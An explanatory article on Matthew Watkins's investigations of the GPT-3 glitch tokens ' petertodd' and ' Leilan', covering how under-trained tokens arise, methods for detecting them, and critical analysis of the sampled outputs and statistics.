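# Matthew Watkins's investigations of the GPT-3 glitch tokens " petertodd" and " Leilan"

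## How the two tokens were found and where they came from

" petertodd" and " Leilan" are two entries in the vocabulary of GPT-3, a family of large language models that OpenAI introduced in 2020. Both are glitch tokens, strings that make a model behave erratically, for instance by failing to repeat them on request. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins came across the first such strings in January 2023, and Watkins spent much of the following year prompting GPT-3 with these two. The models tended to write about villains and cruelty when prompted with " petertodd", and about a mother goddess when prompted with " Leilan". Watkins published his findings on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The main report, *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*, dates from April 2023. A review of the year's work, *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, followed in January 2024, and a post on a dataset of " Leilan"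 texts in February 2024. OpenAI ended public access to all the GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024.

### Tokens, embeddings and the three models

A separate program, the tokenizer, prepares text for a language model by cutting it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and giving each an index number. The model receives these numbers instead of letters. GPT-3 shares a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens with its predecessor GPT-2 and with GPT-J, a smaller open model. The token " petertodd", which includes the space at the front, is number 37444 in that vocabulary.

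The model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers (4,096 in GPT-J) that can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The numbers start out random. Training adjusts them each time the token occurs in the text, so tokens with similar uses end up near one another.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) attributes glitch tokens to differences between the text used to build a model's vocabulary and the text used to train the model. GPT-2's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a sample of text, until the vocabulary is full. A username that appears above every post in a very long thread can become a single token this way. The model's makers then train it, usually on a larger body of text that they may have collected or filtered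 differently. If that text leaves out the thread, the token stays in the vocabulary but hardly ever comes up in training. Its embedding stays barely trained, and the rest of the network gets almost no training in how to process it.

Very little text can be enough to create a token. The developers of StarCoder2, an open model for computer code, published the text used to build their tokenizer, and Land and Bartolo traced several of its long tokens to one document that repeated a very long variable name. Their comparison of models also supports the two-stage account. They confirmed 49 under-trained tokens among 999 suspects in a medium-sized GPT-2. In GPT-J, which has the same vocabulary but learned from different text, they confirmed 200 of 999. In GPT-NeoX, whose makers built the tokenizer from the same dataset they used for training, they confirmed only 10 of 993. OpenAI has not released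 GPT-3's embeddings, so the account remains a well-supported inference for GPT-3 itself.

Watkins worked mainly with three versions of GPT-3. The base model, davinci, only continues the text it receives. OpenAI tuned davinci-instruct-beta to follow instructions, and tuned the later text-davinci-003 further with human feedback to make its answers helpful and polite. All three write one token at a time, scoring every token in the vocabulary and choosing the next one based on those scores. At a temperature setting of 0, the model takes the top-scoring token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer. At 0.7, which Watkins used for most of his larger samples, it sometimes picks lower-scoring tokens, so the answers vary.

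### The discovery

In mid-January 2023 Rumbelow and Watkins were colleagues at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers with an office in London. Rumbelow had asked Watkins to help her cluster GPT-J's embeddings using k-means, a method that sorts points into a chosen number of groups, each centred on its own average. They found some odd strings, and when they asked ChatGPT to explain them, it stalled or answered about something else. Watkins first noticed " SolidGoldMagikarp", which ChatGPT treated as the word "distribute".

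*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins's first report, described a previously undocumented failure in GPT-2 and GPT-3. It also noted that many of the tokens made GPT-3 give different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0, which should not happen. The programme lists the report under Cooper and Watkins, as Cooper is Rumbelow's other surname.

By the day after he noticed " SolidGoldMagikarp", Watkins had a few dozen suspect strings. He pasted each into variants of one request, "Please repeat the string '<TOKEN>' back to me", and recorded what davinci-instruct-beta wrote at temperature 0. The string "StreamerBot" had already produced "You're a jerk". Swapping single quotation marks for double ones could change an answer completely, so he also tried a ruder wording. The next string on his list was " petertodd", so he entered "Please repeat the string ' petertodd'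 back to me immediately!" The model spelled out "NOTHING IS FAIR IN THIS WORLD OF MADNESS!" in capital letters joined by hyphens. Watkins searched the web for the sentence and found no source.

This striking reply was one result from a search through many wordings and many strings. In early 2023 the same prompt gave a long run of the letter "n" about as often as it gave this reply. By the end of the year, after some unexplained change to davinci-instruct-beta, the prompt no longer gave the reply. The ruder wording had produced nothing of note with the other glitch tokens, so the reply led Watkins to study " petertodd" itself and draw larger samples, typically 250 completions per prompt. He soon concluded that under-training might explain why token 37444 caused erratic behaviour, but not why the behaviour took this form.

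### Where the strings came from

Many glitch tokens turned out to be stray strings from the web. A typical example is " davidjl". In *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (June 2023), Willison connects it with davidjl123, a Reddit user who had made 163,477 posts in a forum devoted to counting.

" petertodd" matches the online handle of Peter K. Todd, a Bitcoin developer. GPT-3's completions about the token often mentioned Bitcoin and blockchains, which suggests the token came from his handle. The same vocabulary also contains " gmaxwell", the handle of his friend and fellow developer Greg Maxwell, which supports this explanation. Nobody has established how the two handles became frequent enough to get their own tokens. Nothing GPT-3 wrote about " petertodd" describes the man. Watkins said so at the start of his April report, and he kept the leading space and quotation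 marks throughout so that readers would not confuse the token with a person.

Watkins noticed " Leilan", which was not on the original list, because when he asked text-davinci-003 for a poem about " petertodd", it often wrote one about " Leilan" instead. By 11 February 2023 he had reported that davinci-instruct-beta also failed to repeat the token properly. Leilan is a character in *Puzzle & Dragons*, a Japanese role-playing game for mobile phones. In the game she is both a dragon and a god, drawn as a winged woman with flaming swords. Her element is fire, whereas GPT-3 often made her a moon goddess.

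A LessWrong user who writes as nostalgebraist found the link between the game and the vocabulary. About a fifth of the text OpenAI used to build the token set is publicly accessible, and it contains mangled text dumps from the game, apparently log files. " Skydragon", " Mechdragon" and the Japanese name for Zeus probably entered the vocabulary by the same route. According to Watkins, the dumps inflated the count of " Leilan" when OpenAI built the vocabulary, while ordinary writing about the character was scarce. He found mostly game statistics and dry strategy discussion, plus two pieces of fan fiction from 2015 in which Leilan fights Satan. The token would then have appeared rarely in GPT-3's training data, and in a narrow range of contexts.

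Watkins first listed " Pyrrha", another name that replaced " petertodd" in the poems, among the characters of *Puzzle & Dragons*, but the game has no such character. In footnotes added later, he traced the token to Pyrrha Nikos, a warrior in the animated series *RWBY*. The body of the post still contains the original claim.

### The change of 14 February 2023

For about a month, anyone could reproduce the effect in ChatGPT. It stalled when asked to repeat " petertodd", and when asked for a poem about " petertodd", it wrote verse that Watkins found almost mystical. This stopped on or about 14 February 2023. After that, ChatGPT repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" without trouble, and its poems about " petertodd" were bland rhymes praising the Bitcoin developer.

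Watkins at first thought that OpenAI had deliberately patched the problem after the discovery drew attention. In the April report he suggested that the string was now split into three tokens, " pet", "erto" and "dd", instead of being read as one. ChatGPT could connect those pieces with the names Peter and Todd, which occur together mostly in discussions of cryptocurrency. By January 2024 he doubted that OpenAI had patched anything. He thought it more likely that the company had replaced the model behind ChatGPT with one that used a newer tokenizer, cl100k_base, which has about 100,000 tokens instead of 50,257. Such a routine upgrade would produce the changes he had seen. The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, but the explanation doesn't require OpenAI to have gone out of its way to fix an obscure fault.

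The older GPT-3 models kept their vocabulary, and Watkins continued using them in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out prompts, until OpenAI withdrew them. GPT-4 had no " petertodd" token, so it did not show the " petertodd" phenomenon. It had a token for " davidjl", however, and Willison reported that GPT-4 misread that string as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

### Finding glitch tokens in other models

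Rumbelow and Watkins found their tokens partly by luck. Land and Bartolo later built a systematic detector, which checks the embeddings for signs that a token was rarely or never seen in training. In most models, the training text changes a token's input embedding only when the token appears in it. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks the model's parameters slightly at every training step. An embedding that gets no other updates therefore shrinks towards zero, and the detector can identify it by its small length.

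Some models use one table of embeddings both for reading tokens and for predicting them, and these need a different measure. Training keeps lowering the scores of tokens that are never the right prediction, which pushes their embeddings in a shared direction. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of tokens known to be unused into a reference vector *u*, and compute for every embedding *e* the cosine distance

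1 − (*e* · *u*) / (‖*e*‖ ‖*u*‖).

The result is 0 when *e* points the same way as *u* and grows as the angle between them widens, so low values suggest that a token is under-trained. The last step is to prompt the model to repeat the most suspicious 2 per cent of tokens. A token counts as under-trained if the model still gives it a probability below 1 per cent.

They checked the method on OLMo v1.7, an open model for which they could get each token's number of occurrences in the training text. The measures correlated closely with those counts. The repetition test confirmed 191 of the 49,575 eligible tokens as under-trained, and 175 of those were among the 993 top suspects. Every model they examined had under-trained tokens, typically between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the vocabulary. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many strings, such as " ForCanBeConverted", and GPT-4o's new vocabulary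 introduced more, several apparently from Chinese advertisements.

*Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) surveys later detectors, which use other signals. GlitchHunter goes back to clustering embeddings, GlitchProber looks for unusual activity in the model's middle layers, and GlitchMiner searches for tokens that make the model's next-token prediction most uncertain.

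The problem persists in newer models. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token of ten open models, including Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and GLM-4.7, by asking each model to repeat the string, spell it and count its characters. Between 12 and 20 per cent of tokens failed at least one of these tasks. The test is much broader than Land and Bartolo's, so these figures do not mean that the problem has grown since 2024. One wrong character count is enough for a token to fail, and 15 to 29 per cent of the failing tokens failed only the counting task.

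Tang and colleagues also tested a repair that bears on the ChatGPT episode. Without changing the models, they split each glitch token's string into several ordinary tokens, searching for the split that worked best. This fixed 85 per cent of glitch tokens on average. Undoing only the last merge of the byte-pair algorithm fixed about 37 per cent in a Llama 3.1 model and 41 per cent in Qwen3.8. Much of the trouble therefore seems to come from the use of a single token, as Watkins's explanation of the bland Bitcoin verse requires, though not every way of splitting the string fixes it.

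Evidence on the newest closed models is more limited, but researchers can learn something about OpenAI's systems from gpt-oss, whose weights the company released in 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation, its tokenizer has 201,088 tokens and extends the one used by GPT-4o. Lennart Finke, in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025), used the released weights to argue that GPT-5's training text included phrases from adult websites. One reader objected that the length of an embedding reflects many things besides how often a token occurred.

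Tang and colleagues also list GPT-6, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5 as affected, but they rely on forum posts. In the one they cite for Claude, *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), the prompt was the ordinary words "see the below" followed by a dash. Claude answered with text that looked like other users' prompts, and the post's author suspects that the model was completing an unfinished request. That would be a different fault from the one in " petertodd", because it needs no rare token.

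## What GPT-3 wrote when given the two tokens

Most of Watkins's evidence is text that GPT-3 wrote in response to his prompts. For *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*, he published the logs of his samples and the answers at temperature 0. For some prompts, he also substituted other strings for comparison.

Samples like these can establish how often a particular model writes about a theme when given a particular prompt. If a theme appears in 30 per cent of Watkins's usual 250 completions, that figure is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger differences. But the result holds only for that model and that wording. Without a comparison string, it's also hard to tell whether the theme came from the token or from the rest of the prompt.

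The answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. When Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta "What can you tell me about the string ' petertodd'?", it often answered about another word, such as "nanometre", "neutrino" or "minutemen". He saw no theme in these words beyond a bias toward the letter "n". When he asked more casually "So what's the deal with" the token, the words that came up most often were "tyrant", "antagonist", "entitlement" and "neoliberalism". These words have a clear theme, but the spelling bias remains, as 15 of the 22 substituted words that Watkins lists for this prompt begin with "n" or "ant". When he asked the same model to spell the token out in capital letters, the answers again tended to start with N, and a racial slur came up repeatedly. Watkins suspected that the letter bias and the token's association with words such as "bigot" both contributed.

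### Characters from the Bible to *Doctor Who*

To get answers he could count, Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta which character from a given book, series or mythology was most closely related to " petertodd". The prompt began with a short conversation in which an AI assistant introduced itself. It ended with the first words of the assistant's answer, so the model only had to supply a name. Each row of the table comes from 250 completions.

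| Source of characters | Most frequent answer | Next most frequent |
|---|---|---|
| The Bible | Satan, 75 | Judas Iscariot, 22 |
| *The Lord of the Rings* | Sauron, 78 | Gollum, 71 |
| *Harry Potter* | Voldemort, 89 | Albus Dumbledore, 25 |
| *Star Wars* | Darth Sidious, 93 | Jar Jar Binks, 40 |
| *Doctor Who* | The Master, 151 | The Doctor, 55 |
| Shakespeare | Iago, 78 | Macbeth, 20 |
| Greek mythology | Prometheus, 60 | Hades, 13 |
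| Hindu deities | Shiva, 58 | Vishnu, 48 |
| Tarot cards | The Tower, 142 | The Devil, 35 |

For the Bible, the model also answered "The Devil" 15 times, "Lucifer" 11 times and "The Antichrist" 11 times. Together with "Satan", these make up 45 per cent of the answers, so the result is stronger than the top answer alone shows. The Tower, the most common Tarot answer, traditionally stands for sudden upheaval. Watkins thought the Master scored so highly because *Doctor Who* has an unusually clear pairing of one hero with one villain.

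Other answers fit the pattern less well. Prometheus stole fire from the gods to help humanity. Shiva is a destroyer, but Vishnu and Brahma (41) were named almost as often, and a model that just named the best-known Hindu gods might give much the same list. For *Star Trek* the usual answer was Q (131), an all-powerful prankster rather than a straightforward villain. Watkins gives no counts for a comparison name in any of these lists. Famous villains might come up fairly often for any unfamiliar string, so we can't tell from the lists alone how much the token added.

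text-davinci-003 answered the same questions quite differently. It usually matched " petertodd" with Melchizedek, a priest in the Bible, with the android Data in *Star Trek*, and with C-3PO in *Star Wars*. Its Shakespeare character was the magician Prospero and its Tarot card was the Hermit. GPT-4, which Watkins asked to comment on the list, suggested that these figures share wisdom and isolation. Severus Snape, the model's top answer for *Harry Potter*, is more ambiguous, and Watkins noted that the two models' answers overlapped in some categories. Still, the difference is large enough that " petertodd" cannot have had one fixed character across GPT-3.

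### Poems and folktales

The bleak poems about " petertodd" also came mainly from davinci-instruct-beta. When asked only for a poem about the token, the model wrote about tyrants, rotting bodies, nuclear weapons and the end of the world. One poem begins "Nihilist, nihilist / You're like a rash on my brain". Far fewer had the opposite tone, such as one thanking somebody for the gift of a life raft. Others rambled or dealt with cryptocurrency. Watkins gives no figures for these groups, but he archived 200 unselected poems from each of two prompts so that readers could check his description. The base model, davinci, rarely wrote a poem when asked for one.

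davinci was better at stories. Watkins prompted it with "Tell me the story of petertodd and the duck", then replaced the duck with other animals. In one story a wolf celebrates having driven a sheep to suicide, and in another God is stuck in a loop, punishing a horse over and over. When he used " Leilan" in the same kind of prompt, the result was more often a gentle tale in which a girl finds a wounded animal and nurses it back to health. This is a useful comparison, since only the token changed while the model and the wording stayed the same. But Watkins reports the contrast as an impression and doesn't count the two kinds of story.

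Watkins counted one theme, a quest to conquer, rule or destroy the world or the universe. It appeared in almost 20 per cent of 250 davinci-instruct-beta completions of the opening "This is the tale of petertodd and". davinci produced many similar stories from this opening at higher temperatures, but at temperature 0 its " petertodd" was saving the world.

The most extreme passages show how much a prompt can contribute to the output. Watkins began with "If ' petertodd' were an astronomical object, it would be a", expecting davinci to complete this with "black hole". It generated "planet" instead, then described " petertodd" as "a self-modifying loop". Watkins liked this phrase, so he added the first lines of the completion to his prompt and sampled again. The new prompt reliably produced what he called "a kind of psychotic malevolence". By then the model was continuing a passage that already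 described something stubborn and strange, and that Watkins had picked because it caught his attention.

He then published several dozen memorable lines from these and other completions. They show what the text was like but not how common it was, and some borrow from well-known material. One passage, about a thing that feels no pity or remorse and will not stop until you are dead, closely follows a speech in the film *The Terminator*. Another, "' petertodd' doesn't sleep, it waits", is an old joke about the actor Chuck Norris with the name changed. One would expect stock phrases like these from a language model that has started writing about a menacing character, whatever made it start.

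### The association with artificial intelligence

Watkins's best-controlled results concern another theme, AI. text-davinci-003, which gave the politest completions of the three models, often described " petertodd" as a powerful AI. For three prompts, Watkins repeated the test with "petertogg", an invented name, and with " gmaxwell", a glitch token that matches another Bitcoin developer's handle. The table gives the share of completions that mention AI. In the last row, the figure for " petertodd" also counts mentions of computer algorithms.

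| Prompt | " petertodd" | "petertogg" | " gmaxwell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell me something reassuring about … | about 15% | none | none |
| What do you get when you cross … with language? | about 35% | about 4% | 6% |
| What do you get if you allowed … to steer human civilisation? | almost 60% | about 4% | about 4% |

Watkins acknowledged that the words "steer human civilisation" influenced the answers to the third prompt. But when the same words appeared with either of the other names, only about one answer in twenty-five mentioned AI. The Bitcoin connection can't explain the difference either, since " gmaxwell" shares it and produced many answers about technology and cryptocurrency. However, Watkins tried only one other glitch token, so these figures don't show how unusual " petertodd" was among glitch tokens.

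The effect may arise partly because the model often replaced " petertodd" with another name. In the "reassuring" answers, most of the AI systems were called Proteus, after the shape-shifting Greek god. Almost 25 per cent of the " petertodd" answers about civilisation mentioned Ultron, a robot villain from Marvel comics, while none of the answers for the other two names did. An answer about Ultron will naturally mention AI. The tone also varied. For example, text-davinci-003 wrote cheerful haiku in which Ultron's robots work tirelessly for a better future.

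davinci-instruct-beta made a similar connection, naming Ultron 53 times when Watkins asked about comic-book characters, ahead of Galactus with 18. The published counts for that question add up to 273 instead of 250, so at least one figure is wrong or the sample was larger than usual.

The same kind of evidence is weaker for " Leilan". When Watkins asked text-davinci-003 what kind of technology it would associate with her, 62 per cent of 250 answers mentioned AI and 28 per cent mentioned robotics. Only 3.2 per cent of davinci-instruct-beta's answers mentioned either. Watkins reports no comparison name for this question, and text-davinci-003 may well mention AI when asked about technology, whatever name the question contains.

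### " Leilan" as a goddess

Completions for " Leilan" were more consistent across models than those for " petertodd". Watkins gave each model the unfinished sentence "Leilan is the archetype of" 500 times at temperature 0.7 and counted how many completions mentioned certain themes.

| Theme | text-davinci-003 | davinci-instruct-beta | davinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goddess | 93% | 67% | 43% |
| Motherhood | 66% | 58% | 32% |
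| Fertility | 87% | 16% | 8% |
| Mesopotamia | 87% | 1% | 6% |
| War | 26% | 6% | 15% |
| Love | 15% | 6% | 5% |
| The Moon | 8% | 10% | 3% |

The most common theme in all three models was a goddess, and motherhood was prominent in each. The details varied much more. Only text-davinci-003 regularly placed her in Mesopotamia, and at temperature 0 it described her as the patron goddess of the city of Uruk. Mesopotamian mythology has no goddess called Leilan, and Uruk's patron was Inanna, also known as Ishtar. Watkins suggests that the token appeared in the model's training data in writing about Tell Leilan, an ancient site in Syria. The moon goddess of the poems hardly appears in these answers, which is further evidence that the type of prompt strongly affected the output.

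The word "archetype" in the unfinished sentence makes figures from myth a likely answer. Watkins reports no percentages for another unusual, feminine-sounding name, so we don't know how many of the goddesses were due to the token. The high percentages for text-davinci-003 may also partly reflect the sameness of style that Watkins noticed in its poems, since a model that keeps giving nearly the same answer will score very high or very low on each theme. " Leilan" was not always female. When text-davinci-003 wrote " Leilan" in place of " petertodd" in a story, the character was a brave and noble man about 20 per cent of the time.

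### Stories about both, and the change from anti-hero to hero

Watkins put both tokens in the same prompt because text-davinci-003 so often replaced one with the other. Given "This is the tale of Leilan and petertodd", davinci-instruct-beta repeatedly wrote about twin gods of light and dark, or of fire and ice. In some versions, they had lived in harmony before becoming estranged. He also had davinci write each character's opinion of the other. Its " Leilan" complained that " petertodd" stood for death and entropy and "makes my vines wilt". In text-davinci-003's versions, the two were often allies.

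For *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, Watkins gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4, a large collection of these paired stories and asked it to summarise them. In its summary, which includes no counts, " Leilan" was usually nurturing and often divine. " petertodd" varied more: he could be a devil or a lord of the underworld, but in some stories he was in harmony or in love with her. The destructive role usually went to " petertodd" and the nurturing one to " Leilan". That pattern is more telling than the relationships between them, because a story about two named characters needs some relationship, and rivals, lovers and estranged siblings are among the most common.

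The allies in text-davinci-003's stories fit another result. When Watkins put " petertodd" in the sentence about archetypes and ran it at temperature 0, davinci and davinci-instruct-beta described " petertodd" as an anti-hero, but text-davinci-003 described him as a hero. All three models described " Leilan" as a goddess. Watkins attributes the change in " petertodd" to the human feedback OpenAI used to tune text-davinci-003. He thinks an antagonist did not suit a model meant to be friendly and polite, while a goddess of love already did.

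The milder characters in text-davinci-003's other answers support this reading. But the only evidence for the reversal itself is a single prompt at temperature 0, with no percentages like those for " Leilan". An anti-hero is also still a protagonist, and so differs from the Satan and Sauron of the character lists. Comparing finished models also cannot show that the feedback was the cause, which would require versions of one model from before and after that stage of training.

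### The interviews of late 2023

In the last weeks before OpenAI withdrew GPT-3, Watkins tried to collect as much " Leilan" text as he could. He hoped it might help researchers find a similar character in later models, which would have no such token. Earlier in the year he had interviewed " petertodd" by typing the questions himself. This time GPT-4 asked the questions, and one of the three GPT-3 models answered as " Leilan".

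GPT-4 was told to play K, a warm and curious podcast host with experience of yoga, meditation and psychedelics. At each turn, Watkins's program sent GPT-4 the transcript so far, and GPT-4 wrote the next question. The program added the question and the label " Leilan" to the transcript, and GPT-3 continued from there. The program then removed any stray text after the answer, such as a question GPT-3 had written for K. If the answers stayed repetitive, uncooperative or incoherent over three or more questions, GPT-4 ended the session by returning "BAIL". When a transcript grew too long for the models, the program cut a section from the middle and marked the gap as corrupted text, so GPT-3 always received the opening and the latest exchanges.

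The opening text was leading, even though Watkins partly wanted to avoid the charge that a human interviewer had asked leading questions. It stated that the interview took place after an entity called " Leilan" had surfaced in a language model in 2026, and that a popular theory linked the token to an archetype the model had inferred from its training data. It then listed the themes of earlier " Leilan" outputs, including the divine feminine, moon goddesses, compassion and a fierce protectiveness towards children. K's first question quoted a poem that calls her "a goddess, a daughter". Watkins chose this material to "amplify the signal" he believed he had found. Any capable language model would probably respond to such an introduction in the voice of a compassionate goddess, with or without a glitch token.

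The voice differed between models. davinci wrote grand, poetic speeches and sometimes switched without warning into Tibetan, Arabic or Tamil script. Its " Leilan" could be destructive as well as gentle. In one answer she is a shapeshifter, a trickster and a destroyer, which brings her close to " petertodd". davinci-instruct-beta wrote similarly but tended to end the session. text-davinci-003 would go on indefinitely in the style of a self-help book, and often repeated what K had just suggested. When K asked whether mindfulness, yoga and meditation could become part of daily life in a future society, it endorsed all three by name, so GPT-4's questions also shaped some of what the model wrote.

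The interviews filled more than 6,000 pages, which Watkins later organised into a dataset of 600 transcripts. He didn't expect to ever read them all. The passages he had read seemed coherent enough to support the idea of an archetype, though he left open whether he was seeing meaningful patterns where there were none (pareidolia).

Soon after 4 January 2024, Watkins also made an informal comparison by running the same code with GPT-3.5 models, which divide text into tokens differently. He found that the character "noticeably disintegrated". This gives some support to the view that the token mattered, because if the opening text alone had created " Leilan", one might expect her to persist in GPT-3.5. But GPT-3.5 also differed from the older models in its training, and Watkins published no measurements or blind ratings of the two sets of interviews. A better test would have kept GPT-3 and the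 opening text and changed only the name. Watkins reports no such test, and nobody outside OpenAI could run one after the company withdrew GPT-3.

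## Next-token scores and tests on smaller models

### How often text-davinci-003 replaced " petertodd"

Text-davinci-003 often replaced " petertodd" with other names, and Watkins could measure this more exactly than the tone of a story because he only had to count names. For *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*, he requested a poem about " petertodd" 2,000 times at temperature 0.7. The prompt ended with an AI assistant's words "Sure, here is a poem about", so the model had to name the subject next. " Leilan" appeared in 1,042 of the poems, or 52 per cent. " petertodd" appeared in only 12, or 0.6 per cent, although the post prints this as 6 per cent.

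The other common names were " Pyrrha" (488 poems), " Skydragon" (485) and " Tsukuyomi" (168), a Japanese moon god whose name also entered the vocabulary through *Puzzle & Dragons*. The counts add up to more than 2,000 because some poems contained more than one name. For example, the model might introduce a poem about " Skydragon" and then write about " Leilan".

Made-up names did not cause this. When Watkins informally tried some, text-davinci-003 wrote bland verse about the name he had given, usually praising courage if it sounded male and beauty if it sounded female. But many other glitch tokens did lead GPT-3 models to write a different glitch token. Watkins thought " petertodd" stood out because almost any glitch token could replace it, given the right prompt, while he had never seen it replace another. He planned to test this claim formally.

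The names also depended on the model and the prompt's wording. With nearly the same prompt, davinci usually continued with "him" or "you", and sometimes with a cryptocurrency phrase such as "king of ethereum". Putting quotation marks around " petertodd" changed text-davinci-003's results significantly.

### The study of 4,608 prompts

Shortly before OpenAI withdrew the models, Watkins ran a larger study that depended less on any one wording. He wrote 96 versions of the request, including polite ones, threats and appeals for help with "evil plans for world domination". He combined each with 48 types of text, from psalms and obituaries to knock-knock jokes, which gave 4,608 prompts. Each prompt ended with the assistant agreeing to write the text "about" something.

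This time Watkins used OpenAI's API to record the five highest-scoring candidates for the next token after each prompt, rather than collecting finished texts. The scores show which names came close as well as which came top, and they don't depend on random sampling. He then rescaled each set of five to add up to 1. The table compares these rescaled scores with the earlier poem counts.

| Name | Poems mentioning it, out of 2,000 | Average score over 4,608 prompts | Range of its 100 highest scores |
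|---|---|---|---|
| " Leilan" | 1,042 | 0.2168 | 0.687–0.902 |
| " Skydragon" | 485 | 0.2215 | 0.504–0.615 |
| " Pyrrha" | 488 | 0.1096 | 0.422–0.675 |

" Leilan" appeared in more than twice as many poems as " Skydragon", but their average scores were almost the same. One reason may be that the poem counts include names anywhere in the text, while the scores cover only the first name. The new prompts also asked for many things besides poems. Some requests made " Leilan" a very likely choice, with scores much higher than the 0.615 maximum for " Skydragon".

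According to *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, a request for a beautiful psalm typically led to " Leilan", a request for a futuristic blurb to " Skydragon", and a request for a warning meant to help with world domination to Ultron. When Watkins gave GPT-4 the results, it found a similar pattern, linking " Leilan" with warm and spiritual requests and " petertodd" itself with jokes and blunt demands. This is useful evidence about " Leilan" because the name was not in the prompts, and the model supplied it when asked for something religious or gentle. However, GPT-4 summarized the results and did not test them statistically.

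Watkins compared his rescaled scores with 1,000 completions at temperature 1 and found that the actual probabilities were generally about half as large. An average of 0.22 therefore suggests that the model would produce the name roughly 11 per cent of the time. The size of the error varies from prompt to prompt, so the tiny gap between " Skydragon" and " Leilan" doesn't establish which was more common. Watkins doesn't report running the same prompts with another glitch token in place of " petertodd", so it's unclear how much of the pattern was specific to this token.

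### Why temperature 0 gave two answers

Watkins used the same kind of scores to examine the reply "NOTHING IS FAIR IN THIS WORLD OF MADNESS!", which davinci-instruct-beta had spelled out in January 2023. In December he gave the model the original request followed by the start of the reply, up to "F-A-I-R-". The table shows the five highest-scoring next tokens. The last column gives e raised to the power of each score.

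| Next token | Score | Watkins's rescaled figure | Exponential of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | −1.6255 | 0.2716 | 0.197 |
| I | −1.6530 | 0.2642 | 0.191 |
| T | −1.9575 | 0.1949 | 0.141 |
| line break | −1.9781 | 0.1909 | 0.138 |
| N | −2.8679 | 0.0784 | 0.057 |

Language models turn raw scores, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function. If token *i* has the score *s*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

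*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/*T*),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Watkins took the published numbers to be logits. He had only five of the 50,257, so he ran the sum over those five with *T* = 1. This makes them add up to 1, as if no other token were possible.

The numbers were almost certainly log probabilities instead. A log probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so its exponential is the probability. The exponentials in the table add up to about 0.72, which leaves 28 per cent for all the other tokens. Watkins's appendix contains sixteen such sets of five, and the exponentials in every set add up to less than 1, with a highest total of 0.996. Probabilities of different next tokens can't total more than 1, although the exponentials of logits can. A reader who had inspected the interface's responses also called the values "logprobs".

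On this reading, the probability of "E" was about 0.197 and that of "I" about 0.191, and Watkins didn't need to rescale them. This reading would also explain why his figures in the study of 4,608 prompts were about twice too high. If the top five tokens together had about half of the total probability, rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1 would about double each figure.

At temperature 0, the model should have chosen "E" every time, but Watkins got "E" and "I" about equally often. He suggested in a footnote that the interface would have to use a very small positive temperature instead of zero, because the formula divides by *T*, and that this might lead the model to pick a close second choice. Such a small temperature cannot account for an even split. The two scores differ by 0.0275, so the odds of "E" over "I" are exp(0.0275/*T*), or roughly 900 billion to one at a temperature of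 0.001.

The same reader had a better explanation, which was that the interface always returned the token with the highest score, but the scores changed slightly between calls with the same prompt. Watkins saw this too, as "E" and "I" sometimes swapped ranks. He attributed this to rounding in the calculations, and the reader noted that graphics processors often sacrifice exact repeatability for speed.

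Such a small change can lead to quite different text because each token the model chooses becomes part of the text it continues from. After "E", the model stopped spelling and wrote "Nothing is fair". After "I", it spelled out "IN THIS WORLD". To reach "OF MADNESS!", Watkins had to choose a lower-scoring token by hand four more times, including a "D" that ranked third behind "K" and "N". By December, the famous reply had become very unlikely. If the scores are log probabilities, these four choices and the "I" have a combined probability of about one in a thousand at temperature 1, even before counting the other letters.

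### The change in davinci-instruct-beta

In January, the model had produced this reply without any such help. Watkins had picked davinci-instruct-beta partly because he expected OpenAI not to change it, so he was surprised when the old prompts produced different outputs at the end of the year. The model now often repeated "NOTHING IS FAIRE NOW THAT IS" in an endless loop instead of producing the sentence about madness.

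The model's response to another glitch token, "?????-?????-", changed even more. In early 2023, the model produced an obscene insult every time it was asked to repeat the string. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had demonstrated this on YouTube, so Watkins's records are not the only evidence. By late December, the insult appeared in only 3 of 100 attempts. In the other 97, the model repeated the string correctly, which Watkins had believed it could not do.

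Watkins concluded that OpenAI had trained the model further, though he could not see why it would do that to a model it was about to withdraw. Martin Fell, a reader, suggested that the hardware or software running the model had changed. This is plausible for the " petertodd" reply, because a very small shift in the scores would be enough to change the answer. It could also explain the insult, since a split of 97 to 3 at temperature 0 suggests that two tokens had nearly equal scores by December. But it is impossible to tell from the outputs which explanation is right.

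The change makes Watkins's early results harder to check. If someone tried his prompts in December and got a different answer, that wouldn't show that he had misreported the original. At least one person online had suggested that he and Rumbelow had made up their findings. In response to OpenAI's announcement, he made screen recordings of the most striking outputs, though some no longer appeared by then. It's also risky to compare davinci-instruct-beta's outputs from the spring with those from the interviews in late 2023, because the name may have referred to two slightly different models.

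### The two tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-J

Open models avoid this problem, since researchers can keep a copy of the weights and run it again years later. One reader urged Watkins to switch to Llama 2 70B for this reason, and pointed out that he could create a glitch token by adding an entry to a model's vocabulary and leaving it untrained. GPT-2 and GPT-J already contain " petertodd" and " Leilan", but Watkins had doubts about using them because he thought they had too few layers to show the behaviour reliably.

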